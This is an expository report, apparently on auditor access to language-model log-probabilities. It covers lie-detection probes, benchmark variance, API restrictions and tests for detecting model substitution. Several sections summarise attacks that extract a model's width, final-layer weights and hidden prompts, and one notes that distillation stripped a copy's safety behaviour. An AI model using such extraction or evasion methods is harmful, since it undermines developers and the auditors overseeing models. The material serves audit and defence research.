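| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

Log-probabilities added about 0.04 on average, and the last hidden layer then added another 0.08. With only 100 transcripts, the gains were 0.03 and 0.20. The gains also differed a lot between models. On Mistral, log-probabilities helped slightly more than the last hidden layer did. On Gemma, log-probabilities added 0.007, less than the variation of about 0.01 from redrawing the data.

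More data could make up for not having log-probabilities. A probe with the reply text and 1,800 transcripts scored 0.850, about the same as one with log-probabilities and 560 transcripts (0.847), so an auditor without log-probabilities would have needed roughly three times as much data to do equally well. The gap was smaller with less data, where 300 transcripts without log-probabilities (0.774) nearly matched 180 with them (0.779). More data was less effective at making up for a lack of access to hidden layers. On average, a probe with log-probabilities and 3,000 transcripts still did slightly worse than one with the last hidden layer and 100 transcripts. Extra compute helped little at any level of access, as making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

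The text-only scores probably understate what a real black-box auditor could do. The probe couldn't meaningfully read the replies because it received only their length and a compressed count of their tokens. Lies in this dataset were false answers to questions that the model could answer correctly, such as whether Bishkek is a city, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could have caught most of them from the text alone. Goyal and colleagues accept that other audit methods may do better than their probes with the same resources.

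With full access and the most data, the trained probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were missing from the training data. In one of these new settings, a user states a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and the model lies by choosing a different letter from the one it normally gives. On Llama, AUROC was 0.41 with the text, 0.57 with log-probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. The pattern was the same on Mistral, at 0.46, 0.56 and 0.47. On Qwen, log-probabilities raised the score from 0.53 to 0.76, and adding the hidden layers made little difference.

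Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight numbers describe the model's output in a general way, while hidden layers carry details specific to the lies that the probe learned from. This fits their finding that training on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100 lowered the hidden-layer scores on new kinds of lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, but raised the log-probability scores by 0.033. Even so, 0.57 is barely better than guessing. The replies in that setting were single letters, so the text gave the probe almost no information, and any measure of the model's confidence was likely to help. In the other new settings, more access generally improved detection.

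It is hard to know how far these results apply to the most advanced closed models. The experiments used toy classifiers and open models because they required every level of access and correct answers known in advance. An outside auditor of a closed model would rarely have either, let alone thousands of that model's replies already labelled as honest or dishonest. The differences among the four language models suggest that even a well-measured benefit on one model does not reliably predict the benefit on another.

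### Noise in benchmark scores

Log-probabilities have a simpler use in ordinary benchmark tests, where the auditor reports the share of questions that a model gets right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in such a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since another set might have been easier. The other comes from sampling, since the model might have answered the same question differently on another try. In symbols,

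$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the measured score, $n$ is the number of questions, $x$ is the model's chance of getting a question right, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that sampling adds to the score on one question.

If the answer is a single token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, an auditor with access to probabilities can remove the variance that comes from sampling answers. When the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.7, the question scores 0.7 every time, instead of 1 on 70% of tries and 0 on the rest. In Miller's worked example, the model's chances of success on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, is then 1/12 and the average sampling variance, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, is 1/6, so using probabilities cuts the total variance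 by two-thirds. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error would fall from about 1.6 percentage points to 0.9, as it would if the number of questions were tripled. Charnock and colleagues cite Miller's paper in support of giving auditors log-probabilities.

An auditor can get most of the same reduction in variance by sampling repeatedly. In the same example, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, four times by half, and six times by five-ninths. So for behaviour that is neither very rare nor almost certain, probabilities mainly save the auditor some queries.

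Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, which would make the model give the same answer every time. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread, each score would become 0 or 1, and the variance from the choice of questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The average score can also change. If the chances of success range evenly from one-third to 1, the model averages 67% at its normal temperature and 75% at zero.

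Miller's method doesn't work if the model has to reason before it answers, because the auditor can read the answer's probability only for the particular chain of reasoning the model wrote. That chain often determines the answer, so the auditor learns little more from the final probability than from the answer itself. For such tests, Miller recommends sampling each question repeatedly, until the variance from sampling is small compared with the rest.

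Averaging out sampling noise can take many answers per problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 answers per problem. Sampling contributed about twice as much to the standard error as the choice of problems did, or about 80% of the variance. At that ratio, averaging four answers per problem would remove 60% of the variance, and averaging 16 would remove 75%. The ratio was about six to one for two closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error there by about three-quarters, but each answer is a complete attempt at the task, so the auditor would pay for 18,000 attempts per model.

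## What do token probabilities reveal about a secret model?

Token probabilities reveal facts about a model's final layer. In 2024, two research teams used them to work out the internal width of commercial OpenAI models, and one team also recovered almost the entire final layer of two older models. Token probabilities also contain information about the prompt and help anyone training an imitation of the model. No published attack has used them to recover all the weights of a production model.

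### Why the scores follow a pattern

Information passes through a language model as lists of numbers that are much shorter than the vocabulary. Their length is the hidden dimension, or width. The last of these lists, $h$, holds the result of all the earlier computation. The final layer multiplies it by a table of weights, $W$, to get one logit for every token:

$$\ell = Wh$$

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two, so that $h$ is just two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Its final layer might compute the five logits as

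$$a, \quad b, \quad a+b, \quad a-b, \quad 2a+b$$

If $h$ is (3, 1), the logits are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 7. If $h$ is (1, 2), they are 1, 2, 3, −1 and 4. The model can never output 3, 1, 4, 2 and 6, because the first two logits fix the other three. All of this model's outputs therefore lie on a plane within the five-dimensional space of all possible lists of five numbers.

Someone who sees only the outputs can find that plane. Any two outputs that aren't multiples of each other define it, and every other output is a weighted sum of those two. This reveals the width, because at most two outputs can be linearly independent. The plane also reveals a lot about the final layer, because it depends only on $W$.

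An observer can recover $W$ only up to an unknown rescaling and mixing of its columns, because different internal values can produce the same logits. For example, if $a$ were twice as large and the entries of $W$ were half as large, every logit would stay the same.

Log-probabilities follow the same pattern, since they keep all the differences between the logits. In a real model, the plane becomes a space with thousands of dimensions, which is still small compared with the vocabulary. Llama 3 70B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

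### What the 2024 attacks recovered

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes an attack on five OpenAI models, carried out with the company's permission. OpenAI's customers could see log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but could raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct complete sets of scores.

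| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the team not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths, while the other three models were already being retired. For three of the models, the cost of recovering the final layer is an estimate because the team chose not to extract those weights. For ada and babbage, the extracted layer matched the real one with a typical error of less than 0.001 per weight, after allowing for the unknown rescaling and mixing. In the team's tests on open models, random weights had an error of about 0.02.

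Those tests covered six models, up to the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, and found the width to within one dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the published 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Carlini and colleagues recovered nothing below the final layer. They saw "no obvious methodology" for going further, because the rest of the model isn't a simple multiplication, and they thought knowing this one layer had no immediate practical consequences. They were more concerned that later attacks might build on it. They deleted the data they had extracted. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

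Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000. These implied a width between 4,600 and 4,650. Since developers usually choose powers of two, and faulty outputs can only raise the measured width, they guessed that the true width was 4,096.

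From that width, they also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, as most known models of that width do. This guess is much less well supported than the width itself. The total could be far higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

The two teams drew different lessons. Finlayson and colleagues argued that a competitor who knew the width could not reconstruct the final layer's exact weights or improve its own model, and that providers did not need to change their practices. That seems right about the width alone. But OpenAI evidently considered the width worth protecting for models still in use, and it could help a competitor guess a model's size and running costs.

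The final layer is also a small part of a large model. In Llama 3 70B, it has 128,256 × 8,192 weights, or about 1.05 billion, which is 1.5% of the total. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of about 100,000 and a width of 4,096, it is about 5%. No one could run either model with only the final layer, because the other layers compute its input, $h$.

### Signatures in the scores

Two models with different final layers have different planes, so a complete set of probabilities also identifies the model that produced it. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on versions of Pythia 70M, a small open model, saved during training. An output from one version fitted only that version's plane.

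An auditor could use the plane that contains a model's logits to check whether a company is still serving the model that passed the audit. If the probabilities change but the plane stays the same, the company may have changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the plane changes, the company has probably retrained the whole model or replaced it. The test doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones, and a company that passes off someone else's model as its own could escape detection by retraining it slightly.

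Planes are also easy to forge, because anyone who has found a model's plane can make up outputs on it. The same three researchers found a signature that is harder to fake. Most models adjust $h$ to a fixed length just before the final layer. In the toy model, this would put $(a, b)$ on a circle, and the final layer would stretch the circle into an ellipse lying on the plane. A real model's outputs lie on an ellipse with thousands of dimensions.

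Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, checked outputs from four open models against each model's ellipse. The model that produced the output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude, and one full set of log-probabilities was enough to identify it. They suggest the law could require companies to give their ellipse to a trusted third party. If a company later denied that its model had produced a harmful output, the third party could check the log-probabilities without holding the full weights.

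Finding an ellipse from outputs would also pin down the final layer more exactly than finding the plane does, but it would not reveal any other layer. The researchers managed it only for small models, such as one with 1 million parameters and a width of 64, where the recovered values closely matched the real ones. They estimated that collecting enough outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model the size of Llama 3 70B. For a model of that size, the calculation would then take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they extrapolated this figure from widths of 256 or less and warn against taking it too literally. A faster algorithm could also reduce it.

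Later work has found similar leaks in interfaces that give out less information. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a long enough ranking of tokens from most to least likely, without any probabilities, identifies the model and so serves as its signature. Changing Pythia 70M's weights by at most 0.00012 each changed its signature. Faking a signature is at least as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient solution.

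Complete rankings also let the team approximate Pythia 70M's final layer, but too roughly to reproduce the model's signature. When the team limited the rankings to the top few thousand tokens, the rankings still carried the signature, but the recovered layer was less accurate than the final layer of a sister model trained on similar data. The same trade-off appeared in Olmo 3 8B.

Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, went further and used only the identity of the token that the model picked. Their method recovers the common level of the logits, which even a complete set of log-probabilities hides, by exploiting rounding errors that occur when a customer adjusts token scores. It worked on all 128 test inputs to a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model in each of three widely used programs for running models. In a separate experiment, they extracted the whole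 final layer of a small model, again up to an unknown mixing. All of their tests used public models, and the common level doesn't indicate how likely an output is. The extraction of the final layer matters more, because it shows that an interface can leak weights without returning any probabilities.

### Does the pattern go deeper than one layer?

Carlini and colleagues reached only the final layer because it is the only layer whose weights are linked to the output by a simple multiplication. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a looser structure in how a model behaves across whole prompts and replies. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, they arranged logits in a table, with prompts along one side and continuations along the other. A small number of underlying patterns accounted for most of the table in a wide range of modern models. The researchers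 could even produce a reply to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense.

They also proved that an algorithm can learn models with this structure under certain conditions, and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) develops this theory further. Such an algorithm would learn to predict the model's outputs using its own, simpler mathematical description, so a success would be closer to distillation than to theft of the weights. Still, this work makes it harder to assume that logits carry information only about the last layer.

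### Prompts and other hidden inputs

A model's probabilities depend on everything in its input, including text hidden from the person reading the probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from next-token probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities from many steps of a reply.

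The best version of the method recovered 51% of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word when the prompts resembled the method's training data, compared with 23% for the best earlier method using probabilities. It recovered 60% of coding requests, a type it had not trained on, but only 13% of prompts from a set of conversations about helpful and harmful behaviour. Under the same settings, it recovered fewer prompts from the newer Llama 3 Instruct than from Llama 2 Chat, with rates of 33% and 45% for familiar prompts and 22% and 57% for coding requests.

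These results depend on favorable conditions. The target models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the training data paired 2 million prompts with the target's outputs. The trained system did worse than a text-only method when applied to a different model, Mistral 7B. System messages, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's prompt, were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. On a scale where 100 means every token matches, the method scored 89 on ordinary prompts to Llama 2 Chat but only 34 to 38 on two sets of system messages.

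A model's text output can also reveal its prompt. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs prompts without the target's weights or logits by training a model to predict text backwards. On measures of token overlap, it reports better results than earlier work. Withholding probabilities therefore doesn't keep a prompt secret, though it removes a rich source of information about it.

Logits can leak details of images in a similar way. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there was a blue sphere. The logits for "yes" and "no" revealed little beyond what affected the answer, such as whether the picture was blurred. With more of the top logits, a simple classifier could also tell the sphere's size and material, which the question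 had not mentioned, and to some degree what else was in the picture. Some of this was still detectable in a simulated interface that showed only the top 20 logits.

In most audits the auditor writes the prompt, so it has no need to recover it. But log-probabilities could expose the developer's hidden system message, or user data if the developer runs a test on real conversations without showing them to the auditor. If the auditor publishes or loses a file of complete log-probabilities, someone else might also be able to reconstruct its confidential test prompts.

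### Imitating the model

Distillation is the leak with the clearest commercial value, and logits make it more efficient. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 8% of the time. A student model trained on one reply will probably see only "Canberra", while one trained on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is the most likely mistake and how likely it is. Estimating that 8% from replies alone would take about 740 replies for a standard error of one percentage point.

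*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes this extra information as context that the chosen token doesn't contain, and proposes transforming a model's logits to remove the part most useful to a student model. It notes that earlier defences dealt only with distillation from text. Any such transformation also matters to auditors, because their measurements depend on accurate logits.

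But distillation doesn't need logits. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) copied much of a medical model's ability using only its text replies to harmless questions. The copy lost much of the original's safety behaviour, so the harm may go beyond lost sales. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 statement by OpenAI that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models by misusing an ordinary customer interface for large-scale automated querying.

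A developer that sells text replies to the public has already accepted some risk of distillation. The extra risk from giving an auditor logits depends on how many logits the auditor gets and what they cover. Ten thousand answers to dangerous chemistry questions would be a poor basis for a general-purpose imitation, but they could help someone train a model for dangerous chemistry.

### Customers and auditors

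The Access–Risk Matrix by Hurel and colleagues is one of the few attempts to compare these risks with those of deeper access. The table shows the matrix's ratings for querying a model, with or without logits, and for reading the model's internals.

| Risk | Querying | Reading internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft, including distillation | Medium | High |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium |
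| Getting round safety training | High | Medium |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | Not rated |

"Capability reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one. The report cites the attack by Carlini and colleagues under both this heading and model theft. Its ratings, which it calls "merely indicative", suggest that theft is not the main worry about query access, because the only high rating is for bypassing safety training, which doesn't require logits.

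The ratings are meant for evaluators, but much of the evidence for them comes from attacks any customer could have tried. An auditor is identifiable, works under a contract and has a reputation to lose, while an anonymous customer can open several accounts, has agreed to little more than the terms of service and may be hard to trace. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening an auditor's staff, logging and reviewing its sessions, setting an end date for its access and forbidding it to collect data in the way distillation requires.

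Measures like these should work well against attacks that need many queries. Carlini and colleagues estimated that finding the width of a GPT-3.5 model would take up to 40 million queries, and collecting the ellipse of a model as wide as Llama 3 70B would take about 34 million complete outputs. Either attack would stand out in the logs of an audit meant to test a few hundred prompts. Large-scale distillation probably would too.

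Logging offers much less protection for the width and the final layer if the auditor receives complete log-probabilities. The customers' attacks needed so many queries because each query returned only a few numbers. An auditor with complete outputs needs only slightly more of them than the model's width. An audit that scored 100 replies of 100 tokens each would produce 10,000 outputs, which is more than the width of Llama 3 70B. These would be normal audit queries, so they would not stand out in the logs, and the auditor could do any further analysis later on its own computers. A developer that hands over complete outputs should assume that the auditor could work out the width and the final layer, and rely on the contract to keep them confidential. Returning far fewer numbers per query would make them harder to work out.

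This may be acceptable, because the auditor might be entitled to some of the facts anyway. In the access scheme used by Hurel and colleagues, an auditor at the grey-box level, AL2, can receive logits and limited information about the architecture. A developer willing to disclose the width in confidence loses nothing if the auditor can calculate it. The developer still has reason to care about the final layer, although nobody has yet shown a practical use for it.

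An honest auditor can also be hacked. Hackers could use its login details to query the model while posing as the auditor, or steal its saved outputs and analyse them without sending any queries that the developer might notice. Hurel and colleagues recommend that login details expire automatically and that rules govern how auditors store, send and retain a model's outputs. Session logs have the drawback of showing the developer the auditor's test prompts.

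## Can a restricted API give auditors the probabilities they need?

To score a chosen response of 100 tokens, an auditor needs only 100 of the roughly 12.8 million log-probabilities that a model like Llama 3 70B computes. An API that returned only those 100 would let the auditor calculate the exact score, while revealing far less about the model's final layer than complete outputs do. Few public APIs work this way. Most return probabilities for a short list of the most likely tokens, or no probabilities at all.

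### What each restriction protects and costs

Returning only a short list of the top token probabilities withholds the complete outputs from customers, but it can leave auditors unable to tell whether a probability crosses their threshold. For example, a model might assign these probabilities to candidates for the first token of its reply to a harmful request, while the API returns only the top five.

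| First token | Probability | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.9 | Yes |
| Sorry | 0.06 | Yes |
| Unfortunately | 0.02 | Yes |
| This | 0.01 | Yes |
| As | 0.006 | Yes |
| Sure | 0.0003 | No |
| All other tokens together | 0.0037 | No |

Suppose also that the harmful answer begins with "Sure" and continues with two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The answer's probability is 0.0003 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.00009, well below a limit of 0.001. But the auditor can't tell from the list whether the model passes. The five listed tokens add up to 0.996, so "Sure" could have any probability up to 0.004, and the whole answer any probability up to 0.0012, which is above the limit.

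A short list of the most likely tokens can sometimes show that an answer's probability is within the limit. If two of the answer's tokens are missing from their lists, and the unlisted tokens at each position have a combined probability of at most 0.004, the answer's probability can't exceed 0.000016. But the lists can never prove that an answer with a missing token exceeds the limit, because that token's probability might be practically zero.

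The problem disappears if the service uses top-k sampling and keeps no more tokens than the API lists. Tokens outside the list then can't appear in a reply, so the auditor has all the probabilities needed to test the service under those settings, but not to test the same model under other settings.

Rounding and added noise obscure the exact relations between logits that an observer could use to infer facts about the weights. Their effect on an auditor's measurements depends on how they are applied. Rounding a probability of 0.00003 to four decimal places turns it into zero, while rounding its logarithm from −10.41 to −10.4 changes the probability by only about 1%. Errors build up over a long response. If the API rounds every log-probability to one decimal place, the total for 100 tokens will typically be off by about 0.3, which is a factor of 1.3 in the probability. Random noise with a standard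 deviation of 0.1 on every token would typically put the probability off by a factor of 2.7. An error of that size hardly matters for an answer 1,000 times less likely than the limit, but it could change the verdict on an answer close to the limit.

Threshold audits would be more accurate if the API added up the log-probabilities and rounded only the total. The error would then be at most 0.05, or about 5% of the probability, and the developer would reveal one number per response instead of 100.

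The 2024 attacks on commercial models worked partly because customers could raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that several major providers removed or restricted this option after researchers published the attacks. Without it, rebuilding complete outputs from short lists of tokens is much harder. Honest auditors also lose a way to make a rare token appear in those lists, but they wouldn't need one if the API scored chosen tokens directly.

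The attack that finds the width of a GPT-3.5 model could take 40 million queries, so query limits and logs can guard against it while still allowing a threshold audit. Scoring ten harmful answers to each of 300 requests, each worded 25 ways, takes 75,000 queries. Detecting answers with a probability of one in a million by sampling would take about three million replies for each of the 7,500 prompts, or 22.5 billion in all. A limit of a million queries would therefore be more than enough for the scoring audit but too low for the sampling audit or the attack.

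Some limits have been much tighter. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a Gemini 1.5 Flash user reports reaching the daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls.

A developer can also set up a separate endpoint, an address that accepts requests only from approved users. This could give auditors exact scores and generous limits without offering either to customers. But auditors would no longer be using the public service, and would have to trust the developer that both run the same model.

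### What developers return now

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models. Only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each step. Many of the models behind those 164 endpoints have published weights, so an auditor could compute the same numbers without the API.

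OpenAI returned the top 20 log-probabilities in March 2025, according to a table by Cai and colleagues, and a user has posted a working request for the top 20 from GPT-4.1 nano in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. For OpenAI's reasoning models, however, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". With reasoning switched off, they could get the log-probability of each chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives per token often failed with a server error. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but none from its smaller version, so the failures look more like patchy support than a settled policy.

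Another user, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, claims that OpenAI masks the probabilities of chosen tokens that rank below the top 20. The user gives no evidence, but if the claim is right, the API would hide the probabilities of rare tokens even when the model picked them.

Google has changed its policy on log-probabilities more than once. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. According to Google Cloud's reference documentation, the chosen token's score comes separately because that token may not be among the top ones listed. These scores help an auditor assess replies the model has already written, but the auditor would still have to wait for the model to write a rare reply to get its probability.

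Several users then complained in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that logprobs support for Gemini 2.5 had stopped without an announcement. On the same forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned logprobs but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that this is intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* wrote that previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro had returned them until Google turned the feature off.

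Anthropic returned no log-probabilities in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues' table. None of this evidence covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Anthropic's 2026 models, but providers had been giving customers less over the previous two years.

Other restrictions can hinder an audit as much as missing probabilities do. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a change that makes the API ignore custom temperature, top-k and top-p settings. The API also rejects requests that end with a model turn, so an auditor can't write the start of an answer and have the model continue it. Fixed sampling settings do have one advantage. Customers can't change them either, so an auditor who tests the defaults learns more about what customers can get, though not about what someone with a stolen copy of the weights could do.

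### Interfaces built for research

Structured access gives outsiders more access than customers get, through an interface that still guards against misuse. In a 2023 paper that later proposals build on, Bucknall and Trager examined what access researchers need. Charnock and colleagues cite it for the view that an API can support some grey-box and white-box tools while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. They also cite it for the point that evaluators can interpret a company's reported results more accurately if they can set the sampling controls and know how the company ran its own tests.

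Charnock and colleagues add that auditors need continued access to a model version after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. They would also have developers disclose the deployed service's sampling settings as part of a middle level of information sharing. Cai and colleagues want providers to routinely report log-probabilities and exact model versions, including whether they have quantized the model (stored its weights with fewer digits to cut running costs).

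Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. They warn that remote evaluation is vulnerable to theft and manipulation, and recommend combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. An API that only scores text seems easier to secure than one that returns activations or allows fine-tuning, but it also does less, and most of these proposals would give auditors considerably more than scores.

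An API for threshold audits would need only to score any text the auditor submits, let the auditor choose sampling settings, keep one model version available throughout the audit, and let the auditor switch off the safety filters. Otherwise, a filter could block the prompt and prevent the model from scoring the answer. The API wouldn't need to list tokens the auditor didn't ask about.

### Why identical queries return different numbers

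An auditor who sends the same query twice may get slightly different log-probabilities, even when the model hasn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average.

The cause is rounding inside the computer. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it gets 100.4 twice and rounds it to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of additions per token, with more digits but the same kind of error.

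The order of the additions can depend on the traffic. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the software may divide the work differently for batches of different sizes. Requests may also go to different processors. Temperature does not cause these differences, because they arise before the system picks a token.

An auditor can average out most of the variation by repeating the query. The variation is usually too small to matter unless the result is close to the threshold, in which case the auditor should report a range. Developers could also reduce it by processing the auditor's queries one at a time on fixed hardware, or by using software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, as researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, have proposed. The main difficulty is that small differences don't prove that someone has swapped the model, so tests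 for substitution have to distinguish real changes from this noise.

### Checking which model answered

An auditor's findings apply to the public service only if that service runs the model the auditor tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change substantially during a 20-day audit before release, so even if the provider is honest, the auditor may have tested a model rather different from the one released. A provider might also secretly serve a cheaper model to save money, or use the genuine model only for queries it suspects come from auditors.

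Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting model substitution from text and found quantization especially hard to spot. Classifiers trained on 10,000 replies each from the original and quantized versions did no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking the model to identify itself didn't help either, since its answers might name the developer but rarely gave its size or whether it was quantized. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%.

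They also tried model equality testing, which checks statistically whether two sets of replies could have come from the same source. It had some success with larger models when the provider replaced every reply. When only 20% of replies came from a quantized model, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, the same as its intended false-alarm rate.

Cai and colleagues got a much stronger signal from log-probabilities, but they reported no error rates for this method and concluded that it wasn't accurate enough on its own. It also requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which an auditor of a closed model doesn't have.

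Chauvin and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Their test sends "x" ten times, averages the log-probabilities of the top tokens for the first word of the reply, and compares the averages with previous ones. They tried it on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Its AUROC was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.878 for a set of algebra questions. The margins of error make its lead over the algebra questions uncertain, but it is clearly cheaper. Checking a service every hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with their test, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with the algebra questions.

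The log-probability test also detected much smaller changes. It reliably caught the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions required the removal of one in 16 and model equality testing required the removal of half.

The team monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. It found none at OpenAI. Two providers declined to give details and two others didn't reply, so nobody outside those companies knows how many of the suspected changes were real or what caused them.

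Newer text-only tests have closed much of the gap. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two leading tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but these prompts sometimes produce one of the two and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers found suitable prompts on over three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. During 23 days of monitoring, the test flagged changes on eight of 53 endpoints, and the provider's public log confirmed that one had switched to an entirely different model.

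This method has weaknesses that matter for the most advanced models. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token of the output was hidden. It also works best at very low temperatures, which users can't choose if the API ignores temperature settings.

To check that the service ran the right model from the start, and not just whether the model later changed, an auditor needs a genuine reference for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a local copy of the model, as does *API-TAIL* (2026), which measures how surprising the text of each reply is under the claimed model. Honest providers use different temperatures and hidden instructions, which shift the scores of all replies together, so *API-TAIL* first adjusts for a common shift and then counts the replies that remain very unusual. On longer replies, using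 the whole vocabulary instead of the top 20 tokens raised the detection rate by 62 percentage points.

With 200 ordinary-length replies, it never detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to the previous version of Qwen on the developer's own platform. It detected the substitution 69% of the time when another provider served that version.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires only a trusted endpoint. The auditor repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, and this pattern identifies it. Recording the genuine model's choices takes 5,000 requests, after which each audit takes 250 and costs less than five cents. The test can also reject an honest provider that has changed the model's settings or instructions.

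The table compares the main results. The studies used different models and substitutions, so their figures don't form a ranking.

| Study and test | Reads from the API | Also needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, text classifier | Text | Sample replies from both versions | 49–52% accuracy on quantized models |
| Chauvin and colleagues, averaged log-probabilities | Log-probabilities | Earlier readings | AUROC of 0.915 for $0.14 a year |
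| Chauvin and colleagues, tied tokens | Text | Earlier replies | AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year |
| *API-TAIL*, unusual replies | Text | A copy of the weights | Caught 33–100% of the main substitutes at 10% of requests, with false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits |
| Miao and colleagues, repeated choices | Text | A trusted endpoint | Over 99.5% correct for four models when a substitute answered every request |

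For spotting unannounced changes, then, log-probabilities are cheaper than text but no longer essential. Their larger advantage is in measuring rare outputs.

None of these tests offers much protection against a closed model's own developer. An auditor could use the repeated-choice test to compare the private endpoint it was given with the public one, but the developer runs both and could recognise the questions. A request for "x" every hour would be even easier to recognise. The paper on the rank-based test acknowledges that its method hasn't been tested against a provider that knows how it works.

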